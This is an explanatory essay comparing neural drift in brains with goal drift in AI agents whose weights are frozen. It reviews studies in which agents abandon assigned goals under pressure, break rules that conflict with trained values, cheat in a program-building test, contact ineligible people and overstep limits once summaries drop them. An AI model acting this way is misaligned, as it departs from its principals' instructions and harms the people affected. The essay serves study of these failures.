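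L = L_new + (λ/2) Σ F_k (θ_k − θ*_k)²

where L_new is the error on the new task, θ_k is the current value of weight k, θ*_k is its value after an earlier task, and F_k measures how much that task depends on it. The sum covers all the weights, and the full version adds a separate penalty for each earlier task. The larger λ is, the more strongly the penalty pulls the weights back towards their old values, which serve as a reference copy.

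With a very large λ, the networks' responses to the old images hardly changed, but they learned later tasks poorly. With replay, the networks learned the new tasks and still performed well on the old ones, but their responses to the old images drifted further with each task. These responses stayed grouped by image type, and the similarities between them changed much less than the responses themselves, as in the mouse cortex.

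Si and Qin found the same combination in a different type of network, which learned eighteen tasks modelled on laboratory tests of decision-making and memory. With replay, the network was at least 95 percent accurate on almost every old task at every stage. But the correlation between its whole-trial activity at two stages fell to 0.59 when seventeen tasks separated the stages. Each unit's average activity changed less (a correlation of 0.63) than its timing within a trial (0.43).

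To test whether suppressing drift causes the poor learning, Si and Qin kept replay and added a penalty for any change in the responses to the first task's images. As they strengthened the penalty, drift fell and the first task stayed accurate, but the networks became worse at learning new tasks. This doesn't prove that drift itself helps learning. The penalty may have restricted the weights in other ways, or drift may just be an unavoidable result of the changes that learning requires. Replay in these networks doesn't model how the hippocampus replays activity, so the experiments don't show what causes drift in brains.

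Replacing some parts may even be useful. Networks that train on many tasks in a row gradually lose their ability to learn, and one remedy is to reset some of their weights to random starting values. Van der Veldt and colleagues compare these resets to synaptic turnover. They expect that a network combining resets with replay would keep its skills while its representations drift, though they regard the drift as a by-product of balancing the two, not its purpose.

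An AI model is therefore steadier than a drifting brain mainly because its weights are frozen while the brain keeps learning, not because it runs on silicon instead of cells. Silicon matters because it makes freezing possible. Si and Qin saved each network after every task and could have reloaded any of those versions, but nobody can restore a mouse's brain to its state a month earlier.

### Keeping the parts or keeping the function

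| | Brain | Frozen model | Network still in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts | Most proteins and many synapses are replaced | Weights stay exactly the same | Weights keep changing |
| Response to the same input | Drifts in many areas | Varies only through noise | Drifts, unless the training method prevents it |
| Old skills | Often last for years | Stay | Stay with replay, but fade without protection |
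| New learning | Changes the synapses | Lasts only as long as the text in its context | Changes the weights |
| Return to an earlier state | Impossible | Possible from a copy | Possible from a saved version |

A brain preserves a skill or a value by continually correcting for drift. A frozen model doesn't need to, because its representations don't drift. But if some of its weights become corrupted, it can't relearn what they did, so someone has to restore them from a copy.

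Freezing the weights also preserves mistakes. If training has given a model a bad value, every copy has it, and comparing a copy with the reference copy will show only that the two match. To correct the value, the developer has to change the weights or work around them with instructions.

Even a good value may need to be applied differently as circumstances change. Someone who joined a union to protect factory workers may spend their later years organising delivery riders whose company denies that they are employees. The commitment has lasted partly because the person learned what it required in a new kind of economy. A frozen model can make a similar adjustment if its context describes the new situation, though the context can also lead it away from its goal. Either way, its weights don't record what it learned, so the next session starts without that learning.

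## Goal drift in AI agents with unchanged weights

With frozen weights, the chance that a language model gives answer y to question x is

p(y | x, c)

where c is the rest of the context. The weights fix the function p, but c can change at every step. *Slipstream* (2026) describes the loop in which most AI agents work. The agent reasons about the text so far, uses a tool such as a web search or a code editor, and adds the step and its result to the context. After a hundred steps, the agent's own earlier work may take up most of the context, and its original instructions very little.

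This allows goal drift, an agent's gradual departure from its assigned goal during a task. The context can also change in other ways. When it gets too long, the agent's software usually replaces it with a summary, and many agents save notes that become part of the context in later sessions.

### A simulated fund manager

*Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025) measured goal drift in a stock-trading simulation. The system prompt, which holds an agent's standing instructions, set a fictional investment firm's goal as either maximising profit or minimising the emissions of the companies it invested in. Over 30 simulated quarters, the agent received emails and news articles that favoured the other goal, though none ordered it to switch. Once it began to drift, it also received articles praising its strategy.

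The drift score compares this run with one without any pressure:

GD = φ_b − φ_e

Here φ_b is the share of the budget that the agent invested in line with its goal when it was not under pressure, and φ_e is the share when it was. If the shares are 80 and 60 percent, the score is 0.2. A score of 1 is complete drift, and negative results count as 0.

When the prompt simply gave profit as the goal, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o scored above 0.9, and Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini scored between 0.5 and 0.6. When the goal was low emissions, the four models scored between 0.25 and 0.37. Drift fell sharply in all four when the prompt added that this was their only goal and they should completely ignore the other. Much of the original drift may therefore have come from loose instructions. A human manager might also change course if the fund's investors kept writing that they cared about emissions.

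In a harder version, the agent first had to pursue profit until the fund reached a certain size, and then return to cutting emissions. Longer profit phases led to more drift. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 quarters. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's purchases showed no drift in 240 runs, some with contexts of more than 100,000 tokens, although it sometimes failed to sell all the stocks left over from the profit phase.

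Context length was apparently not the main cause. When Arike and colleagues replaced the detour with one token repeated to the same length, most models drifted much less. When they replaced the agent's replies with random strings, drift grew with the number of replies. This suggests that agents tend to continue whatever pattern of behaviour is in their context, but most of the correlations supporting this explanation were not statistically significant.

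### Taking over another agent's drift

In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) ran the same simulation with newer models. Thirty quarters of pressure caused almost no drift in seven versions of five models.

The team then had these models continue from the record of a GPT-4o mini run that had drifted. Some records came from runs under pressure, others from runs with a detour of 16 or 32 quarters. In a separate test, each model pursued profit for 15 quarters, and then the team changed the system prompt to the opposite goal but kept the model's own record. In the table, "yes" in the first three columns means that the model consistently returned to zero drift within ten quarters.

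| Model | Recovered after pressure record | After 16-quarter detour | After 32-quarter detour | Adopted the reversed goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| GPT-5-mini | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (thinking) | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | No | No | No | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (thinking) | No | No | No | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | No | No | No | No |
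| Qwen3-235B | No | No | No | No |

The models failed in different ways. After the pressure record, Qwen3-235B and the standard Gemini model generally drifted further, while the thinking versions of Gemini and Claude usually identified the right goal but pursued it badly. After the 32-quarter detour, most models invested new money correctly but kept the old stocks, even though the prompt explicitly required them to use the whole budget. Menon and colleagues count this as goal drift, but it could also be a failure to complete the task.

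Whether models inherited drift also depended on the task. In a simulated emergency room, the system prompt told the agents to put insured patients first, while they were pressured to treat the sickest first. When models took over GPT-4o mini's record from a run under this pressure, only Qwen3-235B kept a notable amount of drift. Whether resisting drift is good depends on the original goal, since here the agents that drifted would have treated patients more fairly.

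### Drift towards trained preferences

If drift were just a loss of direction, agents should drift from a rule about as easily as from its opposite. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (Saebo, Gibson and colleagues, 2026) tested this with coding agents that had to follow a rule through twelve programming tasks. For example, one rule required them to pass on user records with names included, under an authorised agreement, and the opposite rule required them to anonymise the records. In some runs, the code comments included arguments against the rule.

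Without such comments, GPT-5 mini followed the rule to leave names in, but with them it broke the rule almost every time. Claude Haiku 4.5 also drifted towards privacy under pressure. Neither model drifted much in the opposite direction. When a rule favoured speed over a security check, GPT-5 mini was breaking it in every run by the ninth task. Grok Code Fast 1, however, drifted most clearly away from privacy.

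Saebo and colleagues conclude that agents more readily break rules that oppose values strongly instilled by training. If so, the agents' compliance with an instruction changed, but the preference they acted on was there from the start. However, some of the comments looked like urgent notices from auditors and lawyers, which might make a careful human programmer hesitate too. The experiment also tested only safety-related values.

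Assigned personalities can fade in a similar way. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) cites a 2024 study that found significant drift within eight rounds of conversation, perhaps because the original instruction has less influence as the conversation grows. *The Governance of Human-LLM Interaction* (2026) reports that over 100 turns, three models told to be cold became warmer, and models told to be sarcastic became less hostile. They moved towards their usual style, so the drift was not random.

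Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, had copies of the same model debate each other for 20 turns on controversial topics. Different models' debates began similarly, but each model's replies drifted towards a distinct end point that was similar across repeated runs. When different models debated each other, some influenced their partners much more than others did. Partners of Claude Haiku 4.5 picked up its habit of commenting on the conversation, while GPT-4.1 nano was easily influenced. These measurements mostly capture wording and style, so they don't show what the models would do in a conflict of values, but they suggest that the direction of drift can be a stable feature of the weights.

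Conversations can also pull a model away from its usual character. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) compared the internal activity of three models during conversations with their activity when acting as a normal assistant. The activity stayed similar in conversations about coding and writing, but became less similar when simulated users sought emotional support or pressed the model about its own nature. The latest user message predicted this similarity well (R² between 0.53 and 0.77), but hardly predicted how much it had changed since the model's previous reply (R² of 0.10). The changes therefore look more like responses to the current message than steady drift, although each message also depends on the conversation before it.

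### Opinions after debate and reading

In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models the same questions before and after they debated or read about a topic. The debates lasted ten rounds and were about moral dilemmas and requests that might be unsafe. For the reading, models read up to 80,000 words by or about political figures and then answered political questions. The team also had the models choose between actions that implied an opinion. The table gives the percentage of stated opinions and actions that changed.

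| Model | Opinions after debate | Actions after debate | Opinions after reading | Actions after reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7 | 40.6 | 13.5 | 10.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.9 | 40.0 | 18.4 | 17.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4 | 23.9 | 12.2 | 9.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4 | 17.8 | 6.7 | 15.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | – | – | 13.0 | 25.6 |
| Grok 4 | – | – | 27.2 | 23.3 |

Reading tended to move stated opinions towards the politics of the text, which chance alone can't easily explain, though it may account for some of the changed answers. Hiding the sentences most closely related to each question had no consistent effect, so the text's general slant seems to matter more than particular facts.

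A changed opinion is not necessarily a mistake, since people also debate and read to learn. The bigger concern is that the user may not notice the change. Geng and colleagues measured the changes immediately afterwards and did not test how long they lasted as the conversation continued.

### Instructions that disappear

An agent can also break a rule because the rule is no longer in its context. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, studied agents that summarise their own work to free up context space. In one test, agents had to rebuild a program under three rules against cheating. Summaries by Claude Opus 4.6 left out an average of 0.51 rules, compared with 1.76 for GPT-5.4 and 2.73 for GPT-5.3-Codex, even though the prompt asked the models to keep such constraints. Across the models, an average of 0.92 rules were missing from the first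 summary and 1.93 from the tenth. Each new summary draws on the previous one, so a lost rule rarely comes back. Similarly, a brain may store a memory again from its latest recalled version.

Salle and colleagues also examined 269 instructions from real coding sessions. Summaries dropped 6.2 percent of the instructions about what to build, but 36.8 percent of those about what to leave alone. An agent can often work out what it was told to build from the files it has written, but instructions about what to leave alone may exist only in the conversation.

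In the program-building test, cheating began before the first summary, so losing a rule doesn't always explain why an agent breaks it. But *The Missing Boundary* (2026) reports that agents never overstepped their limits when a summary included those limits, and did so in 87 percent of cases when it omitted them.

Some instructions are missing from the start. *Intent Drift at SME Scale* (Voroshilov, 2026) simulated a Hong Kong investment firm whose agent emailed clients while a manager pressed it six times to reach more people. When the system prompt specified who was eligible, the agent contacted ineligible people in 4 of 15 runs. When the prompt described its job only as helping with client communications and reporting, it did so in 13 of 15 runs, and in one run it emailed 220 people when only 14 were eligible. The model and the pressure were the same, so missing information explains the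 difference better than a change in the agent's values. But even with clear instructions, the agent searched for ineligible people in every run, which would not have been visible from the number of emails alone.

### Notes carried into later sessions

In *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026) gave eight models saved notes about a user's private life and then a professional task. For example, a note that the user skims novels might lead an agent to run a quick check instead of a thorough one before combining two large product catalogues. Between 38 and 83 percent of the important settings changed for the worse with these notes, compared with 5 to 12 percent with neutral notes.

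The team revised the 105 scenarios to make the effect as large as possible, so these figures come from a stress test. Some notes also shared words with the settings. When the team swapped in notes written for other scenarios, 85 percent of the effect remained for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 41 percent for GPT-5.4. *DRIFTLENS* (2026) reports a related effect on open-ended advice, where stored details about a user changed the models' reasoning by roughly 0.35 to 0.98 standard deviations.

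Correcting an agent's instructions may not undo the effect of its notes. In a small experiment, Tallam (2026), in *Layered Mutability*, changed an agent's description of itself from careful to decisive and let it build up notes from users who rewarded speed. Another model rated how decisive its answers were. The score rose from 2.0 to 7.0. When Tallam restored the original description but kept the notes, it fell only to 5.4, so the share of the change that remained was

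(5.4 − 2.0) / (7.0 − 2.0) = 0.68

A follow-up with two other models used notes unrelated to the tasks, and restoring the description still left the answers far from the originals. Part of the effect may therefore come from extra text of any kind in the context.

### Changed values or a changed situation

The agent's values may have changed during the task, or they may have stayed the same while the agent responded to a new situation, as a mouse stops working for water once it has drunk enough.

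If an agent's weights are frozen, clearing its context must remove any change in its behaviour, apart from random variation, because the model then receives exactly the same input as before. Tallam makes this point about both deleting the notes and restoring the description. Clearing the context as a test therefore confirms only that the model itself has not changed, which was already certain. If "the agent" means the model together with its notes, the test doesn't settle whether the agent has changed, because its behaviour can stay different as long as the notes remain.

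Removing only the source of pressure and leaving the rest of the context in place is more informative. If an agent returns to its goal when the emails stop, it was probably responding to the emails. If the new behaviour continues, the agent's own record is now sustaining it. The handovers after a detour come close to this test, and most models did not fully recover. Repeating the original goal at that point would help distinguish an agent that had lost track of its instructions from one that was no longer following them.

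Another test is whether the change spreads to unrelated choices. A value should affect many decisions, as a concern for fairness does in people, while a copied habit should appear mainly in similar tasks. There is some evidence of wider effects. Lu and colleagues had a model play a role and answer a harmless question, then made a harmful request. The further the role had moved the model from its usual assistant character, the more often it complied (a correlation of 0.39 to 0.52). But a model told to play a demon could comply because of that instruction, without any change in its values.

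Asking the agent about its goal gives slight evidence of whether the goal has changed or the agent is working carelessly. In the trading simulation, GPT-4o mini usually stated a goal closer to the one it had drifted towards, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet never did. A changed goal explains GPT-4o mini's answers better than careless work does. However, a model's statement about its goal also depends on the context, so it may just continue the pattern already there.

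A changed situation explains most of these results better than changed values do. Agents with the same weights drift in similar ways when the experiment is repeated, often towards preferences that came from training, and clear instructions prevent much of the drift. This explanation is weaker for agents that keep lasting notes. If an agent's notes make it favour speed over caution in every kind of task for a year, we could still call its values unchanged because its weights are, but that would be little help in predicting how it will behave.

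Goal drift is dangerous whichever explanation is right, because clearing the context would not recall the emails sent to the wrong people. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) still treats goal drift as hard to detect and correct while an agent works, because each step can look reasonable on its own. Most of these experiments used models that are no longer among the strongest. Newer models may resist simple pressure better, but they also work for longer and accumulate more context.

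People's behavior also varies with the situation. A patient nurse may snap at someone at the end of a double shift. If she is patient again the next day, her colleagues will usually blame tiredness. But nobody can rerun the shift with fewer patients, so they can only wait and see whether the change lasts. Researchers can restart an agent from the same point many times, change a single email and measure the difference.

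A person also learns from having given in. A trade unionist who accepted a bad deal under pressure may regret it for years and be harder to push the next time, but an agent that restarts with the same weights and no notes will be as easy to push as before.
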